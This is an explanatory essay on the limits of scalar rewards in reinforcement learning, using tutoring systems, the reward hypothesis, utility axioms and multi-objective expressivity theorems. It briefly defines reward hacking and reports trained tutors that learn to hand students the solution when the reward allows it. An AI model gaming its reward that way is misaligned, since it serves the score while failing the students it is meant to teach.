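# The limits of reward-only reinforcement learning for value conflicts, fairness and higher-order human values

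## Background: how reinforcement learning uses a reward, and what it is asked to carry

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer system to make a series of decisions. Engineers have used these methods on board games, robot arms and, since about 2019, language models. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. In reward-only training, the designer must express everything they want from the system through that one number.

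A person wants several things at once, different people want different things, and people have opinions about their own wants. Researchers disagree about whether a single reward number can represent all of this. Tutoring software is a good test case because its builders have to choose a number to measure good teaching, and others can check that number against students' later test results.

### A tutor with four moves

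A program that helps one student with fractions might be able to give a hint, give an explanation, set an exercise or offer encouragement at each step. These are its actions. The state is the information it has when it chooses an action, perhaps the student's last ten answers and the number of hints so far. A policy is a rule that maps each state to probabilities over the actions. After two wrong answers in a row, for example, the policy might give a hint with probability 0.7, encouragement with 0.2 and an explanation with 0.1. The environment is everything outside the program's control, including the student, and it responds to each action with a new state and a reward.

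In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, Sutton and Barto note that states and actions can be long lists of measurements, while a reward is always a single number, or scalar. They advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Similarly, a tutor rewarded for every hint it gives would presumably learn to give hints even when they don't help the student.

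The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, requires the state to include everything about the past that affects what comes next. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. So if the designer wants to penalize the tutor more for a fifth hint than for the first, the state has to include a hint count.

The student's actual understanding is harder to include, because the program observes only right and wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) treats cases like this as partially observable, where the program has to act on a belief about a hidden state and usually cannot compute the exactly optimal policy. A tutor's designer therefore starts with a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

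### Adding up the rewards

The program's target is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, which here is one tutoring session. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The objective is then

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The goal is to find the policy π whose sessions τ have the largest total reward on average, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. The formula uses an average because the same hint can work one day and fail another.

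The discount factor γ can change what the tutor learns to do. Suppose the designer gives 1 point for each exercise the student gets right, and the student is now stuck (the figures are invented). If the tutor explains the full solution, the student copies it and then fails three times, for rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0. If the tutor gives a hint, the student struggles for two steps and then succeeds twice, for rewards of 0, 0, 1, 1. With γ = 1, the hint earns more in total, 2 to 1. With γ = 0.9, it still earns more, 1.54 to 1. With γ = 0.5, the explanation earns more, 1 to 0.375.

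Murphy says discounting is used to keep the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end and to push the system to reach its goals quickly. He also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step. These are sensible engineering reasons, but none of them concerns how much a student's later success should count against getting unstuck now, which the choice of γ also determines in the example.

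### Where the number comes from

Often the designer writes the reward as a formula. Sutton and Barto's robot arm gets +1 for each object it places and a small penalty for jerky movement, so even this textbook example combines two goals in one number. *RLTutor* (2021), a system that schedules practice items, uses a model of the student's memory to predict the chance of a correct answer on each item. The reward at each step is the average of the logarithms of these chances over all items. The logarithm makes raising one item from 10% to 20% count as much as raising another from 40% to 80%, so the formula favours material the student has nearly forgotten. A teacher might disagree with that priority.

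A reward can also include less tangible goals. *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning* (2026) models the learner's stage of learning, self-confidence and workload, the last two at three levels each. It defines the reward over those states, so someone has to decide how many points a rise in confidence is worth.

A test can also supply the number. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, train a language-model tutor, EDUARDO, on the student's gain between a test before the dialogue and a test after it. When the student improves, the gain is

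$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

where each p is the share of attempts the student gets right. Going from 20% to 60% earns 0.5, and so does going from 60% to 80%, since each closes half of the remaining gap. The full reward also shrinks the gain when the tutor is long-winded, and replaces it with a penalty when the tutor states something false or hands over the solution. That makes four concerns in one scalar.

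Where nobody can write the formula or set the test, designers turn to a reward model: a model that learns from human or machine judgements to predict a score. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard version. Judges see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model of preference turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

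$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to pick either. When one answer scores a point higher, the judge picks it about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.

If a hundred teachers compare a hint with a full explanation for the same stuck student, and 73 prefer the hint, the hint's score ends up about one point higher. The gap is the same whether the other 27 were careless or hold a different view of teaching. Lambert calls the resulting signal a proxy objective at best, and any proxy leaves room for reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores high but fails to serve the purpose behind the score.

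### Training a language model on a score

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, then trains on examples of questions and good answers. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, a reward model or an automatic check scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more probable. In the common set-up that Lambert describes, the entire answer counts as one action with one score, there is no discounting, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so much of the theory of states and long-run returns is not needed.

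Designers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because that model has useful abilities that optimizing the score without restraint tends to damage.

The starting model therefore complicates any claim about reward-only training. A language-model tutor has already learned a lot about teaching, both good and bad, before reinforcement learning begins. Macina and colleagues report that EDUARDO inherited weaknesses in the emotional side of teaching from its base model, and their reward did not remove them. For such a tutor, the reward's limits restrict what this last stage of training can add or remove.

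### Two families of tutor

Older teaching systems model which skills a student has mastered by estimating them from the student's answers, a technique known as knowledge tracing. The policy then uses that estimate to choose the next exercise. Singla, Rafferty and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Education*, call this the most direct and best-studied use of reinforcement learning in teaching.

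Reinforcement-learning tutors choose from a short list of actions. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) surveys work in which the tutor either gives a hint or poses a problem on a particular skill. In *Towards Goal-oriented Intelligent Tutoring Systems in Online Education*, Deng and Ren (2023) describe a program that chooses at each turn whether to assess the student or set an exercise, until the student masters the target concept or runs out of patience and quits. Researchers still build tutors this way, and *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes one that uses a running summary of the student's history to pick the next item of knowledge.

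These systems were hard to train because a reinforcement learner may need millions of episodes and, as Singla and colleagues noted in 2021, nobody had a realistic simulator of a human student to generate them.

Language models now more or less fill that gap. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) train a tutor in dialogue with a simulated student, a second language model whose parameters stay fixed. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the tutor's next utterance. For each maths problem, the two models hold eight separate conversations of up to sixteen turns. Each conversation gets one score at the end, and the algorithm makes the tutor's words more likely if their conversation scored above the average of its group. The tutor can still make the four moves of the running example, but it isn't restricted to them, so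 the score has to distinguish good teaching from bad across anything the model can write.

The simulated student matters because the score depends on how it responds. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to prompt a language model to act as a student, possibly with a persona, and optionally train it further on transcripts of real students. Macina and colleagues instead use a small model with no persona, which makes its own mistakes rather than acting out a student's.

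*StudentSim* (2026) reports a chess experiment comparing two tutors, one trained with rewards from a purpose-trained student simulator and the other with rewards from GPT-5.4 playing the student. Competitive players rated the first tutor's guidance higher. This is a single proof of concept, and higher ratings don't show that anyone learned more chess.

The distinction between the families may not last. In *Learning What to Change* (2026), a tutoring agent talks with a simulated learner and also keeps a profile of the learner's mastery, confidence and misconceptions, much as the older systems did.

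### Three burdens on one number

In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) treat conflicting values and disagreement among people as separate difficulties for a scalar reward. Values about one's own values are a third difficulty. Each can occur without the others. A tutor with one student can still face competing values, and a tutor with one aim, such as raising exam scores, still has to divide its benefits among students.

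A value conflict is a situation in which serving one value more means serving another less. The student with the fractions wants to finish tonight's homework and also wants to understand it. The tutor faces what learning scientists call the assistance dilemma: too little help leaves the student stuck, and too much leaves the student with nothing to learn. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured this tradeoff. Their reward is the student's rate of correct solutions after the dialogue, minus a penalty λ whenever judge models reject the tutor's conduct. With λ at 0, the student's solve rate rose by 36.2 percentage points and the tutor gave the solution away in 89.5% of dialogues. With λ at 1.5, the rise was 21.2 points and the tutor gave the solution away in 5.4%. Some of the larger gain is presumably copying, since the simulated student could still see the conversation when it answered. Even so,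 somebody had to choose λ, and with it how much the tutor's conduct should count against the solve rate.

Fairness between people concerns who benefits. Suppose one style of hint raises the scores of 80 fluent readers by 10 points and lowers the scores of 20 classmates still learning the language by 5. The average gain is 7. Another style raises everyone's score by 6. A tutor that maximises the average learns to use the first style. These numbers are invented, but the concern is established in the field. Singla and colleagues discuss platforms that steer each new student towards whatever worked for earlier students, and they call for algorithms that ensure equity across groups.

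A higher-order value is a value about one's own preferences, or about how to pursue other values. A student may want hints today and also want to become someone who does not need them. Good tutors therefore fade their support, for example by assigning independent work. Macina and colleagues found that training removed this habit from EDUARDO. They explain that the reward covered only the dialogue on a single problem, while the benefits of fading come later. This is the closest thing to a tutoring example of the problem with higher-order values, but it is imperfect because the simulated student has no wish to become independent, and a reward that covered a school year might have kept the fading in.

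Some researchers hold that a well-chosen scalar reward can express any goal, a claim that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis. Vamplew and colleagues would instead give each value its own entry in a vector of rewards. Other critics think the main problem is combining many people's preferences into one score, and still others deny that higher-order values are rewards at all.

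## The case that one number is enough

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook chapter discussed above, proposed the reward hypothesis, which Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates to 2004. Sutton claims that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising an expected sum of scalar rewards. If he is right, a designer whose tutor balances homework and understanding badly has chosen the wrong scalar reward and doesn't need to add a second one.

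In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues make a different claim under a similar name. They argue that an agent that maximises almost any reward in a rich enough environment will develop the abilities people call intelligence. A squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. An agent that earned +1 for each round pebble it collected might learn about tides, persuade people to help it, and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation.

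This thesis is about abilities. The pebble collector could become very capable even if its human helpers affected its reward only by supplying pebbles, so the thesis gives no reason to think that one reward can represent human values. Silver and colleagues distinguish it in a footnote from the reward hypothesis, which is the claim that bears on value conflicts.

Silver and colleagues argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. It can also come from a person's thumbs-up or questionnaire, which helps with goals that people recognise only when they see them. To researchers who build special methods for multi-objective problems, they reply that a general solution would cover these special cases, whereas a solution to a special problem usually doesn't generalise.

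Either scalar or multi-objective reward could be seen as the more general problem. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that a scalar is a list of rewards with one entry. But a list of rewards together with a rule for combining them also yields a single number. The case for one number therefore depends on whether such a rule always exists and whether it can be faithful to what people want.

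In a January 2022 forum post, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". They disagree with him and quote only that sentence, so readers have to infer his reasoning. Most plausibly, it starts from the fact that an agent has to act.

### Every choice implies a price

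*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Each time a light turns amber, the taxi brakes or drives on. Its designer may never have compared a minute's delay with a small risk of collision, but any rule for when to brake implies such a comparison.

A decision can reveal how someone weighs one value against another, as the tutor that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained illustrates. Suppose a school refuses to discuss λ, the penalty for bad conduct, but picks the tutor with λ at 1.5 over the one with no penalty. On the results given earlier, it has given up 15 solved problems per hundred dialogues to avoid 84 giveaways, so it treats a giveaway as at least as bad as losing 0.18 of a solved problem. Picking the tutor with no penalty would imply that a giveaway is no worse than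 that.

Trading off the same two goals at inconsistent rates is wasteful. In an invented example, a school gives up three solved problems to prevent one giveaway in fractions, but refuses to give up one solved problem to prevent a giveaway in algebra. If it allowed one more giveaway in fractions and one fewer in algebra, it would gain three solved problems and lose one, with the same number of giveaways. If the school objects that giveaways do more harm in fractions, it can state a separate rate for each subject.

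So a defender of scalar reward can say that designers must set a trade-off either way, and can only choose whether people see it. A parent who thinks a giveaway is worse than 0.18 of a solved problem can object to that figure because it is visible. Vamplew and colleagues, who are critics of scalar reward, concede part of this. They acknowledge that an agent with a vector reward also turns it into a scalar, though it does so internally, after receiving a separate reward for each objective.

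The argument proves less than it seems to, though. A single choice only sets a bound on the implied weight, and only many consistent choices can narrow that bound to a figure. A school that chose its tutor by tossing a coin weighed nothing. Publishing a weight doesn't guarantee honesty either, since few parents could work out from "λ = 1.5" what the tutor will sacrifice to avoid a giveaway.

### From preferences to a utility

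The exchange-rate argument assumes that consistent exchange rates exist. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions under which they do. Their theory deals with preferences between gambles, which suits reinforcement learning because choosing a policy means choosing a probability for each way the session could go. The theory requires a person's preferences to satisfy four axioms. Here A, B and C are gambles, p is a probability, ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ∼ means "is exactly as good as".

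- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. The person can be indifferent but cannot lack a view.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a matching coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
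- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some p at which pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Bowling and colleagues call this a break-even point.

Suppose a teacher is judging four ways a session could end (the figures are again invented). In the best ending, which scores 1, the student understands fractions and has finished the homework. In the worst, which scores 0, the student has done neither. By continuity, some gamble between the best and worst endings is exactly as good to the teacher as an ending where the student understands but hasn't finished. Suppose that gamble gives a 0.7 chance of the best ending, and the equivalent gamble for a student who has finished without understanding gives a 0.4 chance. These chances are the teacher's utilities for the two middle endings.

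The teacher can now compare two tutors. One mostly gives hints, and its sessions reach the best ending 20% of the time, understanding alone 50% of the time and the worst ending 30% of the time. The other mostly explains, and its sessions reach the best ending 10% of the time and finished homework alone 90% of the time. Independence lets the teacher replace each middle ending with the gamble the teacher considers equally good, without changing how the tutors rank. The hinting tutor is then equivalent to a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55 chance of the best ending, and the explaining tutor to a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46 chance, so the hinting tutor is better according to the teacher's own preferences.

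Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles as the person does. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

This result is stronger than the claim about weighted combinations in *Reward is enough*. In the example, understanding alone is worth 0.7 and finished homework alone 0.4, but the two together are worth 1, not 1.1. A utility function allows values to interact in this way, so the objection that values can't simply be added up doesn't apply to the theorem.

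### From a utility to a reward at each step

A utility for the whole session still has to become a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues note that one method always works: pay the agent the change in utility that each step brings. If h is the history so far and t is the new step, the reward is

$$r(t;h) = u(h\cdot t) - u(h)$$

and the payments add up to the utility of the session. With rewards of this kind the four axioms are enough. But each payment can depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

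To get a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time that they call temporal γ-indifference. They state it in terms of preferences between gambles. In terms of utilities, it comes to

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A)-u(B)\,], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$$

where t·A means step t followed by the continuation A. Putting the same step in front of two continuations may weaken the preference between them but may not strengthen or reverse it.

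A teacher who thinks that one hint helps and a second does harm violates this axiom. At the start of a session, the teacher prefers a continuation that opens with a hint to one that opens with an exercise, but after a hint, that preference reverses. No value of γ between 0 and 1 can produce that reversal. The hint count described earlier solves the problem by making a first hint and a second hint different steps. A similar remedy works for some goals that penalise unpredictable results, where the right action depends on how the session has gone so far.

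The main theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and u ranks all gambles over histories as the preferences do. The discount can differ from step to step, and the preferences determine it. In the earlier example of the stuck student, an engineer's choice of γ decided whether the hint or the explanation earned more. Under the theorem, γ is part of what the designer wants, and the designer isn't free to set it for convenience.

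Bowling and colleagues also cover cases where the designer sees more than the agent does. For example, the designer of a tutoring agent might see test results that arrive weeks later, and could calculate the reward from those.

Bowling and colleagues find that, on their reading of Sutton's words, the hypothesis holds for Markov rewards exactly when the five axioms do. They describe this result as neither a simple confirmation nor a refutation. Murphy similarly says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues take goals to be preferences about what happens, so a wish about how the tutor would behave in situations that never arise doesn't count. According to *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Some of those tasks are wishes of this kind.

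### Which axioms would a person with conflicting values reject?

Experiments by psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky show that people often break the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that people's goals are distinct from how they behave in pursuing them. That seems right, since a student who gives in and copies an answer may still want to understand it. People who would break an axiom and stand by that choice on reflection pose a more serious challenge.

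Completeness is the axiom most likely to fail. A parent might have to choose between a tutor who would make her son better at maths and one who would make him more confident, and be unable to say which is better. If she were merely indifferent, a slight improvement to either tutor would settle the choice, but one extra mark on the maths test doesn't. She seems to have no preference, which Bowling and colleagues distinguish from indifference, citing the philosopher Ruth Chang on the difficulty of comparing justice with mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), co-written by Bowling's co-author David Abel, accepts that anyone who takes the reward hypothesis as true can encode only goals that leave no room for incomparable or incommensurable values.

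A scalar reward has to set how many marks a gain in confidence is worth, and the tutor will then apply that rate in every session, whether or not the parent believes in it. A defender can answer that the son will get one tutor or the other anyway, but the reward does more than settle that one choice.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses biology to argue against completeness. On its account, evolution produces grass and grasshoppers, which no single scale can rank, and keeps whatever survives without maximising anything. This is less convincing than the parent's case, because nobody has to rank grass against grasshoppers to train an agent, and a pass-or-fail standard such as survival is a complete ranking with two levels.

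People who give one value strict priority over another reject continuity. A teacher might hold that a tutor must never tell a student something false, whatever the gain in solved problems. Continuity implies that a small enough chance of a falsehood would be worth accepting for a better session. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward comes close to a strict priority with a single number. The solve rate can't exceed 1, so with λ at 1.5 any dialogue the judges reject scores below any they accept. But the tutor maximises the average reward. One more rejection per hundred dialogues lowers that average by 0.015, and a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the solve rate offsets it. A larger λ increases the gain needed to offset a rejection, but that gain is always finite.

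Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops a theory of rewards ranked by strict priority. But few people seem to hold strict priorities consistently. Parents who say nothing matters more than their child's safety still send the child to school by bus, accepting a tiny risk of a crash for an ordinary benefit.

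People who think in terms of limits violate independence. Suppose a school wants its tutor to have the highest possible solve rate while giving away the solution in at most 5% of dialogues. Consider three tutors with invented results.

| Option | Giveaways | Gain in solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor A | 4% | 20 points |
| Tutor B | 8% | 30 points |
| Tutor C | 0% | 10 points |
| Half A, half C | 2% | 15 points |
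| Half B, half C | 4% | 20 points |

The school prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. If it assigns a random half of its students to C and the rest to either A or B, both mixtures respect the limit, and the school prefers the one with B. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that maximising one reward under a limit on another can fail to meet their definition of a goal.

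A defender of scalar reward would object that the limit treats 4.9% and 5.1% as completely different but 0% and 4.9% as equally good. That is a fair criticism if the limit is meant to describe what the school ultimately cares about. But schools and regulators do set limits, often because they can agree on a limit when they can't agree on how to weigh the competing goals.

### Finding the number

Even if we accept all five axioms, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists. It assumes a complete ranking of every gamble over every possible history, which no designer has written down.

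The axiom about time makes the designer's task smaller. Suppose the tutor with four moves observes only whether the last answer was right or wrong. A session of sixteen moves allows more than four billion sequences of moves. If the axiom holds, the designer needs only eight rewards and eight discounts, one of each for every pairing of an observation with a move. Bowling and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can compute them from the preferences.

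But with so little in the state, the axiom will almost certainly fail, because a teacher also cares about how many hints the student has had and what the student understands. Each thing the designer adds to the state to make the axiom hold multiplies the number of rewards the designer has to find. A language-model tutor could need a separate reward for every utterance in every conversation.

According to McGill University's *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides on the 2021 paper of the same name, coming up with the right reward function is surprisingly easy in certain circumstances. The slides cite *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which includes algorithms that construct a reward for a task whenever one exists. Those algorithms need a precise account of the desired behaviour, such as a list of acceptable policies, and a designer who is torn between homework and understanding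 doesn't have one yet.

Sutton has not abandoned the reward hypothesis. In August 2025 the Canadian research institute Amii published his talk on OaK, a proposed architecture for superintelligence, and The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way* lists the hypothesis as one of OaK's three principles. The Tech (2026) reports that he was still arguing for agents that learn continually from experience at MIT in May 2026.

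In his work with David Silver, Sutton has been more careful about where the reward should come from. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that pursuing a single reward signal "does not on the surface appear" to give a general-purpose AI that users can steer reliably. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a scalar reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or return exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Feedback from users, such as how satisfied they are, would adjust the network over time.

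This approach lets the signal change but keeps it a single number. Silver and Sutton add that the user's feedback can be treated as the single overall reward, with the network's output as a means of increasing it. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post of August 2026, objects that they don't explain which signal should dominate when two conflict. In tutoring, the conflict could reappear in the feedback. If students report high satisfaction after copying a solution, the adjustment could shift the reward towards giving solutions away. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct such mistakes by trial and error, but acknowledge "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

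## The case that competing values need more than one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and colleagues argue that a tutor with competing aims, such as helping a student make progress on tonight's homework and work independently next month, should receive a vector reward instead of a single number.

Part of their argument is theoretical. They accept that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but argue that such combinations can't produce every behaviour a person might reasonably want. A small example shows why.

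### Three ways to teach a lesson

Suppose a school scores lesson policies on two measures, progress now and independence later (the figures are invented). Progress now is the share of tonight's problems the student gets right. Independence later is the share of similar problems the student can solve alone a month from now. A policy that explains everything scores (1, 0). A hands-off policy that leaves the student to struggle scores (0, 1). A mixed policy of hints and occasional explanations scores (0.4, 0.4). For simplicity, every student taught under a policy gets exactly that policy's scores.

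A school that cares about both values might well choose the mixed policy, because each of the others leaves the student with none of one value. But suppose the designer trains the tutor on a weighted sum, with weight w on progress and 1 − w on independence, where w lies between 0 and 1. The three policies then earn

$$\text{explaining: } w \qquad \text{hands-off: } 1-w \qquad \text{mixed: } 0.4w+0.4(1-w)=0.4$$

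Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the mixed policy loses under any weights. It would lose even if it scored (0.49, 0.49).

All three policies lie on the Pareto front, the set of policies for which any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. On a graph of progress against independence, the mixed policy sits below the straight line joining the other two. Vamplew and colleagues call this dip a concave region of the front, and a policy inside it never has the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. A designer who tried every weight in turn would see the tutor switch at w = 0.5 from leaving students alone to explaining everything, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise existed.

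### Tossing a coin

The school could also toss a coin for each student, using the explaining policy on heads and the hands-off policy on tails. Across many students the average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beats the mixed policy on both objectives. Yet each student gets all of one value and none of the other. Half finish their homework but can do nothing alone a month later, and the other half make no progress tonight.

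To compare these options, the school needs a utility function, a rule that turns a pair of scores into one number. Suppose it uses the minimum, so that a pair is only as good as its lower score. It still has to decide whether to average the scores before or after taking the minimum:

$$u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R})]$$

Here **R** is one student's pair of scores. The expression on the left is the utility of the expected return. Under this class-average criterion, the school averages each score over all students and then takes the lower average. The expression on the right is the expected utility of the return. Under this per-student criterion, the school takes each student's lower score and then averages those.

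| Policy | Average scores | Equally weighted sum | Class-average criterion | Per-student criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands-off | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The class-average criterion favours the coin toss and the per-student criterion favours the mixed policy. Judging by the average is reasonable when all the benefits go to one party, as when a taxi company pays the fuel bill for its whole fleet. Students don't pool their understanding, so the per-student criterion seems better for a tutor.

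The answer also depends on how long an episode lasts. If the tutor sees the same student for ten lessons and the scores add up, it can alternate between explaining and standing back, provided it remembers what it did last time. Each student then collects 5 points of each value, compared with 4 under the mixed policy.

### The scalar reply: remember more and pay at the end

A defender of scalar reward can accept everything so far and still argue that the designer doesn't need a vector. The designer can add the student's running totals for progress and independence to the state, give the tutor no reward during the episode, and at the end give it a reward equal to the lower of the two totals.

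The return from each student then equals u(**R**), so maximising expected return also maximises the per-student criterion. The expected return is 0 for explaining, the hands-off policy and the coin toss, and 0.4 for the mixed policy. An ordinary algorithm with a scalar reward would therefore favour the mixed policy. The same method works for any other utility function of the two totals. Discounting doesn't change the ranking if all episodes have the same length, because it shrinks every final reward by the same factor.

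So if the school judges student by student, the example counts against weighted sums but not against scalar reward in general. The method has drawbacks. The reward arrives once, a month after the lesson, and the learner has to work out which of many hints led to it. Someone also has to measure progress and independence separately before combining them, so the vector of scores exists even if the learner never receives it.

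The class-average criterion is harder to rescue. Take any scalar reward, including one that depends on the whole history of the lesson, and let J be a policy's expected return. Because the coin toss uses each policy half the time,

$$J(\text{coin toss}) = \tfrac{1}{2}J(\text{explaining}) + \tfrac{1}{2}J(\text{hands-off})$$

The coin toss earns the average of what the explaining and hands-off policies earn, so it can be optimal only if they earn the same, and then both are optimal too. But both score 0 on the class-average criterion, the lowest score in the table. A tutor trained on a reward that makes the coin toss optimal could explain everything to everyone without losing any reward.

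A longer memory of the student doesn't help, because under the class-average criterion, explaining everything to one student is good only because another student gets the opposite treatment, and the first student's history doesn't show how the other was treated.

The designer could treat the whole class as one episode, record the class averages in the state and give the lower average as the reward at the end. A tutor that used the explaining policy with exactly half the class would receive 0.5. This reward produces the split that the criterion favours, but each student still gets one value and none of the other.

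Also, few people would probably endorse the class-average criterion on reflection. It ranks the explaining and hands-off policies as equally bad, but a coin toss between them as better than either. This violates the independence axiom, as the school with a 5% limit on giveaways did.

### What no Markov reward can express

Several theorems extend these points beyond the three policies. Most of them concern Markov rewards, so the reply that a scalar reward can work if the state includes history is relevant to each one.

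In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, David Abel and colleagues consider tasks described by a list of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each type of description, they find a task that no Markov reward can express.

Their simplest example can be restated in terms of tutoring. A tutor alternates between arithmetic and geometry lessons, and in each subject it either explains or stands back. The school wants the student to experience both styles, so it accepts any tutor that explains in exactly one subject. A Markov reward assigns a fixed number to each style in each subject. These numbers are a₁ for explaining and a₂ for standing back in arithmetic, and g₁ and g₂ for the same styles in geometry.

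The two acceptable tutors earn a₁ + g₂ and a₂ + g₁, while the two unacceptable tutors earn a₁ + g₁ and a₂ + g₂. Each pair earns a total of a₁ + a₂ + g₁ + g₂, so the acceptable tutors can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies each subject's payments by the same factor for every tutor.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by generating small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching Markov reward. The share that could be matched fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. A school's wishes are unlikely to resemble random sets of policies, so these experiments don't show how often a tutor's designer would run into the problem.

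The theorem covers deterministic policies in finite, known environments, but not rewards that depend on history. If the state records which style the tutor used in the last arithmetic lesson, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the tutor uses the other style in geometry. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks events and selects which reward applies, can express a preference of this form.

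A vector reward can solve the problem without memory. The designer counts lessons with explanations in one entry and lessons without them in the other, and requires at least one of each in every pair of lessons. The acceptable tutors score (1, 1) and pass, while the others score (2, 0) or (0, 2) and fail. According to Shuwa Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards can pick it out. The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a tutor that tosses a coin once per student, and then either always explains or always stands back, also averages (1, 1).

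### Several objectives, risk and possibility

A rule for balancing competing objectives can rank policies by their expected returns on several Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward produces the same ranking, in the same environment with the same discount, only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns.

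A single reward cannot capture the class-average criterion, except in special cases such as when one objective always has the lower score. It also cannot capture strict priority, or maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another.

The proof relies on the fact that Markov rewards are added up over time. For any policy, we can count how often it takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight if there is a discount. The expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. Every objective's return is therefore a linear function of the counts, and so is the return of any single reward meant to replace those objectives. The minimum of two returns generally isn't a linear function of the counts.

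This theorem requires the single reward to rank every policy correctly, including bad ones. Skalse and Abate justify this by noting that training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The limit would disappear if only the best policy mattered, because they show that for any policy that doesn't randomise and depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal.

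In the example, a designer could reward the tutor for each move that the mixed policy would make, but would need to know that policy before training began, which largely defeats the purpose of training. The theorem also doesn't show that the best available weighted sum would perform badly. Skalse and Abate leave the size of that loss to future work.

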